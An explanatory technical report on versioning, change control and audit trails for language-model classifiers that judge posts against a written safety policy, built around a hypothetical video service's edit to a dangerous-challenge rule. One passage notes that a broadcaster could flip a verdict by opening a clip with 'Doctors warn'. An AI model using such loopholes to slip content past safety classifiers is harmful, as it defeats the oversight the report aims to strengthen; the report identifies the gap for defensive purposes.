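# Change control and audit trails for AI classifiers that read a written safety policy

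## How a classifier reads a written policy, and how that differs from a fixed rule

Online services that host users' posts, and companies that sell access to AI models, keep written rules about what they allow. Human moderators cannot check every post against those rules, so software makes most of the first decisions. A classifier is software that sorts items into categories, here "violation" and "allowed". Older classifiers are word lists or statistical models trained on labelled examples. In a newer kind, the policy-reading classifier, a language model reads a written policy and an item, then decides whether the item violates the policy. It needs no retraining when the rules change, because an edit to the policy text applies from the next item onward.

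This convenience creates risks for whoever is responsible for the system. Retraining was slow, but it required people to collect data and run tests before the classifier changed. With a policy-reading classifier, anyone who can edit the policy file can change how a million posts a day are handled, and may leave no record of the edit. Change control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to approve, test and record such edits. An audit trail is the stored evidence from which someone can later work out what the system decided and which version of the policy it used. Engineers have long used both for ordinary code, but how much of that practice carries over depends on how a language model uses a policy to reach a decision.

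The basic method is to write a policy document and give it to a general-purpose language model as a prompt, along with the text to judge. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) gave an early description of it. Willner and Chakrabarti found the method brittle, since changing only the order of the policy's sections could change the results. They also thought the models of the day were too slow and too expensive for live moderation. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built specifically to classify text against a written policy.

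### One post, from policy to label

The two models, 120b and 20b, are named for their approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI made them by further training its open gpt-oss models, and anyone may download and run them. They follow the design of an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts.

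A hypothetical video service judges 1 million posts a day under a policy on dangerous challenges, which are dares that spread among viewers. Version 7 of the policy allows news reports about a challenge, but version 8 allows them only if they leave out details a viewer could copy. A regional broadcaster uploads a clip reporting that two pupils are in hospital after the "cinnamon challenge", in which players swallow a spoonful of dry ground cinnamon within a minute.

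gpt-oss-safeguard handles text only, so the service sends the caption and a transcript. The setup in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input that carries the operator's instructions, and the post in the user message. The system message also holds a setting for reasoning effort: low, medium or high, with medium as the default. The model then writes its reasoning in one channel, working through the rules as they bear on the clip, and its answer in another. (The reasoning is useful to a reviewer, though it can contain invented content.) For the answer, the service can ask for a bare 0 or 1, or for a label with a rule number. Under version 8 the correct answer to the clip would look like this:

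`{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "V2"}`

Under version 7 it would be 0. What happens next, whether removal, a lower ranking or a human review, is up to the service.

The text in the system message is called the policy prompt. OpenAI recommends that it have four parts. For the video service, a much shortened version might read as follows.

| Part | Version 7 | Change in version 8 |
|---|---|---|
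| Instruction | Judge the post under the criteria below. Return 0 or 1 and the number of the deciding rule. | None |
| Definitions | Dangerous challenge: a dare or stunt, passed from viewer to viewer, that could injure someone who tries it. | None |
| Criteria | V1, violation: urging people to take part. V2, violation: steps, amounts or materials for taking part. A1, allowed: warnings and safety advice. A2, allowed: news reports about a challenge. A rules override V rules. | A2 goes on: "that leave out details a viewer could copy" |
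| Examples | "Try it tonight and tag three friends": 1, V1. "Pupil in hospital after dare, police say": 0, A2. | One more: a news report that gives the amount and the time limit: 1, V2 |

The eight-word edit to the rule is similar to wording in real use. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policy prompts with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, and the prompt on dangerous activities allows "News reporting without replicable detail".

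A policy prompt is rarely the same text as the public policy that users see. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the word counts of four platforms' policies, including 3,014 for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. OpenAI puts the best length for a policy prompt at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model still gives reasonable output at about 10,000 tokens. A prompt usually covers one subject, so it doesn't need to include a platform's whole policy, but someone still has to select and condense the relevant rules, and the classifier enforces the condensed text.

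The best length for a short policy is unsettled. OpenAI says its range comes from "early testing". When Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models detailed rules for each label in addition to the label definitions, accuracy rose by up to 25% and the share of posts the models flagged fell by about half. Those models were different from OpenAI's, so both findings can be right. Either way, the amount of policy text changes the verdicts.

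### Four things that can change

The verdict on an item can be written as a function of four arguments:

*v = f(P, x, M, s)*

Here *P* is the policy prompt, *x* the item, *M* the model snapshot (one identified, fixed set of weights) and *s* the serving settings. If the settings make the model's word choice partly random, *f* can return different values for the same inputs.

The policy team controls *P*, which moves from version 7 to version 8 in the example. The item, *x*, can change even when the clip does not. If the video service replaces its speech-recognition software, the classifier may receive a different transcript of the same clip. *M* changes when the service, or an outside supplier acting on its behalf, installs a new release. *s* includes the reasoning effort, the degree of randomness, the software and hardware that run the model and, for a model that returns a score, the cutoff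 above which the service counts the score as a violation.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at its three levels of reasoning effort on policies they wrote for the test. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags).

| Reasoning effort | F1 on the test policies | Average time per item |
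|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.7% | 8.1 seconds |
| Medium | 86.6% | 22.1 seconds |
| High | 77.7% | 63.0 seconds |

The score fell by nine points at the highest reasoning effort, even though the policy, the items and the weights were unchanged. More effort can also help. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of policy-reading models, found that raising the effort of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 from low to maximum clearly improved its results on complicated policies and made little difference on simple ones. An operator therefore cannot predict whether a change in effort will raise or lower the score, so a settings change needs the same scrutiny as an edit to the rules.

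### Where the policy sits in the older kinds of classifier

A fixed rule, such as a word list or a logical condition, is carried out by ordinary code. The rule *r* is both the text and the mechanism, so the result *v* for an input *x* is *v = r(x)*. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, give a standard example of how such a rule can fail. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters inside the town's name. The filter was wrong to block them, but anyone with its word list could have worked out beforehand which names it would block.

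Word lists are poorly suited to the change from version 7 to version 8. A list containing "cinnamon challenge" matches the dare, the warning and the news report alike. The service could approximate version 7 by exempting accounts of registered news outlets, but no list of words can identify "details a viewer could copy", as version 8 requires.

A trained classifier handles context better than a fixed rule, but it doesn't read the policy. People label thousands of examples under the written rules, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI describes it, such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This can be written as *v = g(x, M, s)*, where *M* is the product of training on labelled data. The policy is not an input because it affects the result only through the labels. If the video service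 adopts version 8 on Monday, a trained classifier goes on enforcing version 7 until people have relabelled the news reports and engineers have retrained the model. Willner (2026) writes in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that the relabelling alone takes weeks or months. He co-founded Zentropi, which sells an alternative to this approach, but the sequence of steps is not in dispute.

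One hybrid design is easy to mistake for a policy-reading classifier. A language model reads the written policy and uses it to generate and label training examples, and engineers train a classifier on them. The policy may sit in a repository with a version number, but the running classifier never receives it. An edit to the policy affects the verdicts only after someone has generated new data and retrained the classifier. OpenAI uses a related method, which it calls deliberative alignment, to teach its chat models its safety policies during training. When examining a hybrid system, it is useful to know which version of the policy produced the weights now in service, because the latest version in the repository may be newer.

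A model can accept a written policy as input without following it, so whether it does has to be measured. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, is a language model trained to detect a fixed list of harms. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard and 0.44 for the general model from which Meta had built it, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports a similar result on the company's own benchmark of how closely verdicts follow the supplied criteria, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045 and Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766. Zentropi has a product to sell, but its result for Llama Guard is consistent with that of Majumdar and colleagues.

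### How accurate the policy readers are

In the main test reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and asked it for a label under each one.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
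| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The 46.3% score understates how often the classifier's individual verdicts are right, because an item counts as correct only if the model matches the human label under all the policies. Nine right out of ten counts as a failure. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were ten, and errors under different policies were independent, 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of 92.6% per policy (0.926^10 ≈ 0.463). With five policies, it would be 85.7%. Errors probably cluster on difficult items, in which case the true accuracy per policy is lower than these estimates. The table is a sound ranking of models on OpenAI's own material, but a poor guide to how often a single verdict will be wrong.

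The differences are much smaller on two public test sets. On a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has an F1 of 82.9%, against 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scores higher, with 81.0% against 79.3%.

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. The first is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so they may be the right choice for a complex and stable risk. The second is the computing power it needs. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning. For the video service, a million posts a day is 11.6 a second. At the 8.1 seconds per post that Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured for low effort, the service would be processing about 94 posts at any moment, and at high effort about 730.

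OpenAI addresses this by first running small, fast classifiers that pick out posts that might concern a given risk, and sending only those posts to the policy reader. If the filter passes one post in fifty, the 94 fall to about two. But the filter is usually a trained classifier, and its criteria for a dangerous challenge are fixed in its weights. The policy reader never checks the posts it drops against version 7 or version 8, and editing the policy doesn't change which posts are dropped.

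Cost has since become much less of a constraint, with several small policy readers appearing in 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's model of 4 billion parameters takes an average of 33 milliseconds per item when it judges text under a custom policy without writing out its reasoning. Mistral's Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, takes a yes-or-no question instead of a policy document. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, it ties gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 84.9% on standard text tests, but scores 91.3% against the larger model's 94.1% on rules unlike those in its training.

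Prices have changed as well. If each check by the video service takes 800 tokens for the policy and post together, a million posts a day use 800 million tokens. At Zentropi's list prices, that costs $8 a day with CoPE-B-S1 and $2,000 with GPT-5.4, which scores about the same on Zentropi's benchmark. At $8 a day, there is little reason to use a pre-filter.

The models that are cheap to run don't explain their verdicts, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. Shieldstral returns one number between zero and one, and PolicyLM, which the moderation company Musubi released in October 2026, returns one such number per category. Some models let the operator choose. The model in *SingGuard* (2026) can return only a label, or go through the rules one by one when someone will need the evidence. Nemotron has a similar option, although Singh and colleagues found that reasoning did not uniformly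 improve the verdicts.

Accuracy on complicated policies has changed much less. *SafePyramid* contains 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. A model gets credit only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In unfamiliar, invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
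| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The scoring is again harsh, and a service that needs only a yes or no has an easier task. Still, the middle column is the relevant one for the video service, because version 8 puts a condition on an exception. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b the rules one at a time, each with the relevant context already sorted, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model can evidently apply most single rules but fails when it has to apply about thirty together, so there is reason to keep policy prompts short and split long ones.

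Results on real posts look better, but they come from a sample of 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which only 27 were unsafe. The best model that Majumdar and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy in its prompt, against 0.22 for the moderation system Bluesky runs. Gemini found about two thirds of the unsafe posts, but nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's system found about one in eight of the unsafe posts and flagged no harmless ones.

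### Five properties of a fixed rule

Change control deals with what happens between two points in time, which accuracy figures for one policy at one moment don't measure. For this, engineers rely on five properties that a fixed rule has by construction and a policy-reading classifier may lack. The definitions use the notation above, with *P₇* and *P₈* for the two policy versions.

1. Repeatability: the same input gives the same output. Two runs with identical *P*, *x*, *M* and *s* return the same verdict.

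2. Locality: an edit affects only the cases it names. The change from *P₇* to *P₈* names news reports about a challenge, so for every other item *f(P₇, x, M, s) = f(P₈, x, M, s)*. Suppose that 2,000 of the day's million posts are such reports and that 300 of them give details a viewer could copy. Version 8 should then turn those 300 from allowed to violation and leave the other 999,700 verdicts alone.

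3. Monotonicity: a stricter text never frees an item. *P₈* forbids everything that *P₇* forbids and something more, so no post that is a violation under *P₇* may come out as allowed under *P₈*.

4. Invariance under rewording: if two texts mean the same, they give the same verdict on every item. It should make no difference whether rule A2 speaks of reports that "leave out details a viewer could copy" or "omit details that a viewer could imitate".

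5. Closure: nothing outside the text decides. The verdict depends on *P* and *x* alone, so replacing one model snapshot with another leaves it as it was. A word list meets this condition trivially, because the words are the whole of the rule. A language model brings along whatever else it learned in training, including views of its own makers on what is dangerous.

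## Putting the policy text, prompt and model under version control

A verdict also depends on the model snapshot and the serving settings, so the label "version 8" is not enough to identify what produced it. To find out later how a post was judged, the video service has to version every part that can affect the verdict and record which versions ran together.

### The parts and the release that binds them

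Engineers keep such parts in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every state of the files and records who changed what and when. The table lists the video service's parts, with invented entries for the release that introduces version 8.

| Part | Entry for release DC-147 | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Version 8, as published | The communications team rewrites the help page |
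| Policy prompt | Video prompt, revision 31 | Someone corrects a typo directly on the server |
| Examples | Six, revision 9 | An engineer swaps one to settle a complaint |
| Output instructions | 0 or 1 with a rule number | An edit reaches only one of two copies in the prompt |
| Template | Harmony layout, fixed start date | The software inserts today's date |
| Model snapshot | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hash of the weight files | A supplier installs a new release |
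| Numerical precision | As released | An engineer loads a compressed copy to save memory |
| Reasoning effort | Low | A new configuration omits it, and the default, medium, applies |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.10.2, named graphics card | A routine security update |
| Answer parser | One retry, then human review | The new parser counts an unreadable answer as "allowed" |
| Thresholds | Pre-filter passes scores of 0.05 and above | An engineer raises the cutoff to cut costs |
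| Transcription software | Version 4.2 | The supplier updates it |
| Pre-filter | Trained classifier, May weights | Nobody retrains it after a policy change |
| Escalation rule | Appeals and accounts of news outlets go to a person | The review team shortens its queue |

The answer parser is the code that extracts the verdict from the model's output. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, say that anyone reporting on such a classifier should disclose its parsing and retry rules, among other settings. One of the models they tested, Gemini-3-Flash, returned malformed answers on 55 of 300 items. At that rate, the rule for handling unreadable answers affects more posts than most policy edits do.

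The service writes all fourteen entries into one file, a manifest, and computes its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a different string. Where a part is itself a file, the manifest holds that file's own hash. If *hᵢ* is the entry for part *i* and *H* the hash function, the release identifier is

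*r = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₁₄)*

and a change to any part changes *r*. DC-147 is just a short name for people to use. Without such an identifier, the label "version 8" fixes one part of the fourteen. If each of the other thirteen had only two versions in circulation, 8,192 different classifiers could carry that label.

Every decision record should include the release identifier, because a timestamp doesn't reliably show which release classified a post. At 11.6 posts a second, about 7,000 posts arrive during a switch that takes ten minutes to reach all servers, and either release might have classified any of them. Some operators also deliberately run two versions side by side. OpenAI presents this as an advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, since policy teams can compare alternative definitions in production without retraining.

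### Hashing what the model receives

A hash of the policy file alone is not enough, because the model receives more than that file. The gpt-oss models take their input in a format called harmony. OpenAI's code for harmony puts the reasoning effort and a conversation start date in a system message, and the operator's instructions in a separate developer message. In the serving program vLLM, a function documented in *harmony utils* builds the system message from the model's identity, the reasoning effort and a start date. If the software fills in the current date, the system message changes daily even if the policy file doesn't.

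The service should therefore assemble the complete prompt exactly as the server would, with a fixed placeholder in place of the post, and hash the result. The start date also has to be constant, or the hash will change daily. Hashing the assembled text also reveals small accidental changes, such as an editor turning straight quotation marks into curly ones or a line break being lost between two rules.

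When a provider hosts the model, the operator can hash only the request it sends. According to OpenAI's *prompt guidance*, models from GPT-6.2 onward place the top-level instructions field after the input, at least in the Responses API, one of the company's interfaces for developers. If a service that keeps its policy in that field switched to GPT-6.2, the policy's hash would stay the same, but the model would read the post before the policy. OpenAI recommends putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input to make repeated text cheaper to process, which also puts the policy before the post.

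The release identifier, approval dates and review notes should go in the manifest and the change log, not in the text that the model reads. When Weng and colleagues added such material to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped (jitter included), mostly from safe to unsafe. Rule numbers such as V2 should stay in the text because the model needs them for its answer, but nobody should reuse one. If version 9 dropped V1 and renumbered V2 as V1, every older record that cites V1 would point to the wrong rule.

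### From the public rule to the prompt

The public policy and the policy prompt start as two wordings of the same rules, but they diverge unless changes to them are coordinated. A policy team may revise the public text without anyone updating the prompt. Or an engineer may add an example to the prompt to stop the classifier from flagging harmless posts, which creates an exception that no user can read about. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to verify whether a prompt conveys the policy's intent to the model, so people often have to compare the model's verdicts with human labels.

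Length also causes drift. For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each category to 300 to 600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples of each kind. Uncut, Meta's policies would fill about 58 prompts of 600 tokens. One prompt can hold several policies, but OpenAI found that each added policy reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

One public rule is therefore written in several operational forms. The video service might have one prompt for captions and transcripts, another for comments, and a one-sentence question for a small model that can't take longer input. The rule also appears in the labelling guide behind the pre-filter and in the handbook for human reviewers. If the team moves the video prompt to version 8 and forgets the comment prompt, the classifier will allow a comment under the clip that copies the banned details from a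 news report.

A clause-tracing table helps to prevent this. It pairs each clause of the public policy with the lines of the prompt that carry it out, and each operational form needs its own. For the video prompt, with an invented public policy, it could look like this:

| Public policy, version 8 | Policy prompt for videos | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Do not encourage dangerous stunts or challenges. | Definition, V1 | Prompt is narrower: only dares and stunts "passed from viewer to viewer" |
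| 4.2 Do not show how to do them. | Definition, V2 | Narrower in the same way |
| 4.3 We allow warnings and safety advice. | A1 | Same wording, but A1 overrides V2 |
| 4.4 We allow news reports that leave out details a viewer could copy. | A2, one example | Same |
| 4.5 We restrict videos of children taking risks to adult viewers. | None | Human reviewers apply it, because the model receives no images |
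| None | "A rules override V rules" | Absent from the public policy |

Two of these mismatches would matter in practice. First, the public policy forbids showing how to do a one-off stunt, but the definition in the prompt leaves such stunts out, so the classifier has no basis to flag them. Second, version 8 treats a news report that gives the amount of cinnamon and the time limit as a violation but allows a doctor's warning with the same two details, because rule A1 has no conditions and overrides V2. A broadcaster could change the verdict by opening the clip with "Doctors warn". The policy team may accept that result, but it should know about it before version 8 goes live.

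The table belongs in the same repository as the prompt. The repository can then block any edit to the policy or the prompt until someone has updated the matching row or confirmed that it is still correct.

### Classes of change and who signs for them

Responsibility for a policy-reading classifier is shared by people in more than one organisation. Palla and colleagues name policy writers, prompt engineers and model providers. When a verdict is wrong, they write, it may be impossible to tell whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or the interaction of the two. Palla (2025), in the conference slides for *Policy-as-Prompt*, assigns the policy's intent to the trust and safety team, the structure of the prompt to the machine-learning engineers, and contextual accuracy to the provider. Because the provider does not sign the operator's changes and can make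 its own, somebody inside the video service has to be accountable for the choice of model.

Five classes of change cover most of what the service will meet.

| Class | Example | What it triggers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | "Omit" replaces "leave out" | A comparison of old and new verdicts on the same posts | Policy owner and an engineer, neither of them the author |
| Clarifying | A new example settles whether the name of the spice counts as a detail to copy | The same, plus new gold-set items for the doubtful case | Policy owner and engineering owner |
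| Substantive | Version 7 to version 8 | Full re-certification, an update of every operational form, notice to users | Head of policy, engineering owner, legal counsel |
| Emergency | A new dare spreads overnight and staff add a rule that names it | A short test, expiry after 72 hours, full review before any extension | Policy lead and engineer on call |
| Model or software | A new snapshot, lower precision, a server update | The full gold set under the unchanged policy | Engineering owner and policy owner |

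The policy owner signs off on a new model because it can change enforcement as much as a new rule can. Clarifying and substantive changes are easy to confuse, and a team in a hurry will prefer to label a change clarifying because that class gets less review. A workable test is whether human reviewers disagreed about the affected posts before the edit. If they agreed and the edit reverses their answer, the change is substantive, even if it looks small. An emergency that began with the latest release usually needs no new policy text, because restoring the previous release is faster and the service has already tested that release.

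Editorial changes cause the most trouble. The author of the change vouches that a person would read both texts alike, and may well be right, but can't know whether the verdicts stay the same without running the classifier. Palla and colleagues tested several wordings of one moderation policy on 2,115 requests for music playlists, using GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise wording, a difference well within chance. Yet the two prompts gave different answers on some of the same requests. Some of that disagreement may be jitter, but accuracy figures cannot rule out a large real difference. Two prompts with those scores could disagree on as few as 0.07% of items or, if they never erred on the same item, as many as 42% (21.10% + 21.03%).

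On the video service, an editorial edit with an excess flip rate of only 0.1% changes 1,000 verdicts a day, more than three times the 300 that version 8 is meant to change. If editorial edits could skip testing, people would also label other edits as editorial.

Requiring a second person to approve each edit protects against deliberate misuse by the author as well as mistakes. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. The approval requirement works only if the repository rejects edits that a second person hasn't approved and the servers load only approved releases, because a written rule alone would not have stopped a determined employee.

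Palla and colleagues note that extensively documenting every minor change is a needless burden, but that with too little documentation nobody can follow how enforcement evolves. They propose a "prompt genealogy", which records each change to a prompt's structure, formatting and phrasing, and the reason for it. They compare it to version control for software and to tools that track versions of datasets. Software can do most of the recording. Git already stores the author, the time and the exact difference between two texts, and a script can attach the test results. Running the old prompt twice and the new one once over 10,000 posts would cost 24 cents at Zentropi's list price for its own model, or $60 with GPT-5.4.

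A person has to supply the reason for a change, and people tend to leave it out. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how developers edit prompts in software repositories, found change notes that read only "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Other notes explained the edit, such as by saying it made a model produce questions in the right format more reliably. One such sentence is enough for an editorial edit, and the service can collect a week of editorial edits into a single release.

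### The entry for version 8

A substantive change should have a full entry in the change log. The entry for the move from version 7 to version 8 might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release and class | DC-147, substantive |
| Old text | "A2, allowed: news reports about a challenge." |
| New text | "A2, allowed: news reports about a challenge that leave out details a viewer could copy." |
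| Other edits | One new example: a news report that gives the amount and the time limit (1, V2) |
| Reason | Viewers copied a challenge from news clips that gave the amount and the time limit |
| Expected direction | From allowed to violation only |
| Expected size | 300 posts a day, plausible range 230 to 370 |
| Affected clauses | Public 4.4; prompt A2, and V2 through the new example |
| Known side effect | A warning with the same details stays allowed under A1 |
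| Other operational forms | Comment prompt and reviewers' handbook updated; pre-filter checked, no change |
| Author | Policy analyst |
| Approvers | Head of policy, engineering owner, legal counsel |
| Test report | TR-147, full copy stored with the release |
| Start time | Monday 2 November 2026, 09:00 UTC, new uploads only |
| Rollback target | DC-146, the complete release |
| Rollback trigger | More than 600 newly flagged news reports in a day, or confirmed flips outside news reports above the limit in TR-147 |

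Teams are most likely to leave the expected size field blank, but they need it to test the entry. Suppose that before the edit, two reviewers read a random 400 of the service's news reports about challenges and found that 60 gave details a viewer could copy, or 15% with a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points. If the service gets 2,000 such reports a day, the classifier should flag about 300, with a range of roughly 230 to 370. If it flags 900 on the first day, the team can tell at once that it is applying "details a viewer could copy" more broadly than the reviewers did. Without a forecast, the team could take the 900 flags as a sign that the policy was working.

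A rollback restores a complete release because restoring the old sentence alone would leave any other changes in place. It does not restore posts that the service has already removed, so someone has to send those to human review.

### When somebody else runs the model

A service that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines can keep the weight files indefinitely. With a hosted model, the provider decides which weights run. The usual precaution is pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 instead of the general name gpt-5, because the provider may later point the general name to different weights. Pinning protects the service from an unannounced move to a newer model, as long as the provider keeps serving the same weights under the snapshot's name.

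This protection lasts only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less if safety or compliance requires it. Its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. GPT-4o mini, the model in the experiment by Palla and colleagues, shuts down on 14 January 2027 with three months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. Some customers can arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Everyone else has to re-certify with another model before the shutdown date. OpenAI publishes these dates in a form that a script can check daily.

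Six months is less time than it sounds, because the old prompt may not suit the new model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers not to treat that model as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to start from the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. A forced change of *M* then means changing *P* too. Unless the team first tests the new model with the old prompt, it can't tell which change caused a flip.

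The provider can also change the hardware, software or precision behind a pinned model name. To estimate how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) for more than four months in 2025 and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

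Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but it does show that open weights do not prevent changes when another company runs the model. None of the changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. With only 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, however, the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year, and smaller changes would have fallen below the threshold.

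An operator can run this check for about 14 cents a year per endpoint if the endpoint returns probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It finds inputs for which a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the answers, then monitors the answers to those inputs. A policy team could do something similar with borderline posts. An alarm from either method should open a change in the model or software class, just as if an engineer had requested it.

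Prompts and test reports need the same care as models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI is closing its hosted store of reusable prompts and the dashboard where customers run evaluations. It tells developers to move prompt text into their own code. A change-log entry that only links to a report on that dashboard will lose its evidence. A rollback target can also disappear. A release pinned to gpt-5-2025-08-07 can no longer run after 11 December, even if nobody at the service has changed it. The team should record the shutdown date beside every such target in the log and certify a replacement before that date.

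## Recording each decision so that it can be examined later

To show what happened to a particular post, the video service needs a decision record, the stored data about one verdict. A release identifier shows only which classifier the service was running. Suppose a parent complains in March 2027 that the service left up the broadcaster's clip about the cinnamon challenge. The current policy, version 8, forbids the clip, so staff who check the clip against it will conclude that the classifier made a mistake. Only a record from October can show them that the verdict was correct under version 7, which was in force then.

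### The fields of a decision record

The service judged the clip on 28 October 2026, five days before version 8 took effect. Its record, with invented entries, looks like this.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | When did the service decide, and in what order? | 412,608,233; 28 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Post | Which post was it? | Post 88-4471, account of a regional broadcaster |
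| Input | What exactly did the classifier read? | Caption and transcript, 1,140 characters, with their hash |
| Pre-filter | Did the post reach the policy reader? | Score 0.31, passed |
| Release | Which policy, prompt, model and software were in use? | DC-146 and its full hash (policy version 7) |
| Settings, as the server reports them | Did the model run as the release specifies? | Reasoning effort low, randomness (temperature) 0, seed 42 |
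| First raw output | What did the model return? | `Allowed under rule A2.` |
| Parsing | Could the software read it? | No; one retry with the fixed format reminder |
| Second raw output | What did the model return then? | `{"violation": 0, "policy_category": "A2"}` |
| Parsed verdict | How did the software interpret the answer? | Allowed, rule A2 |
| Reasoning trace | What reasons did the model write? | 212 words, stored separately, with their hash |
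| Action | What did the service do with the post? | Published it without restriction |
| Human review | Did a person check the verdict, and what had that person seen? | Yes, because the account belongs to a news outlet. Reviewer 17 chose "allowed, A2" at 14:41 without seeing the model's answer |
| Link | Has anyone altered the log? | Hash of the preceding record |

The service has to store the classifier's raw output at the time of each decision, because rerunning a policy-reading classifier on the same input may not give the same result. A fixed rule would need far fewer fields, because anyone could recompute its result from the input.

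The record deliberately repeats the settings in the release manifest. If the server falls back on its default reasoning effort, the manifest will still list "low", and only the value the server reports will show the difference. The record should include both raw outputs because the retry added a format reminder, so the model answered a slightly different prompt the second time.

Each post that the pre-filter drops also needs a record, with "not judged" in place of a verdict. If the filter passes one post in fifty, 980,000 of the day's million records will be marked this way. If they were marked "allowed" instead, later counts of verdicts would include posts that the policy-reading classifier never examined.

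The human review came 38 minutes after the verdict. The table shows the two together, but in the log the review is a new entry that refers to the verdict's entry. The service adds appeals and reversals in the same way, so nobody has a legitimate reason to edit an old entry.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, arrived at similar fields by analysing the hazards of their own tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA. The tool uses language models to draft the same kind of hazard analysis for engineers. The hazards they found included an unlogged model call and governing instructions that changed between runs.

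Each run of the tool now produces a run manifest containing the tool's version, the model, the temperature and seed, hashes of the system description and the instructions, and the full command that started the run. A second file has one line per model call, with the time, hashes of the prompt and response, their lengths, the delay and any error. If an engineer exports a report that failed its checks, the manifest also includes the engineer's written justification, word for word. The video service could use the same field to record why reviewers overrule the classifier.

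### Hashes, chains and trees

A record is useful in a dispute only if both sides are confident that nobody has changed it. Storing a hash beside each record lets the service detect accidental damage, but someone who edits a record on purpose can compute a new hash to match.

A hash chain makes this harder by feeding the hash of each record into the calculation for the next. If *rᵢ* is record number *i* and ∥ means joining two strings end to end, then

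*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)*

Here are three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broadcaster's clip, allowed, A2 | GENESIS | 9f3a |
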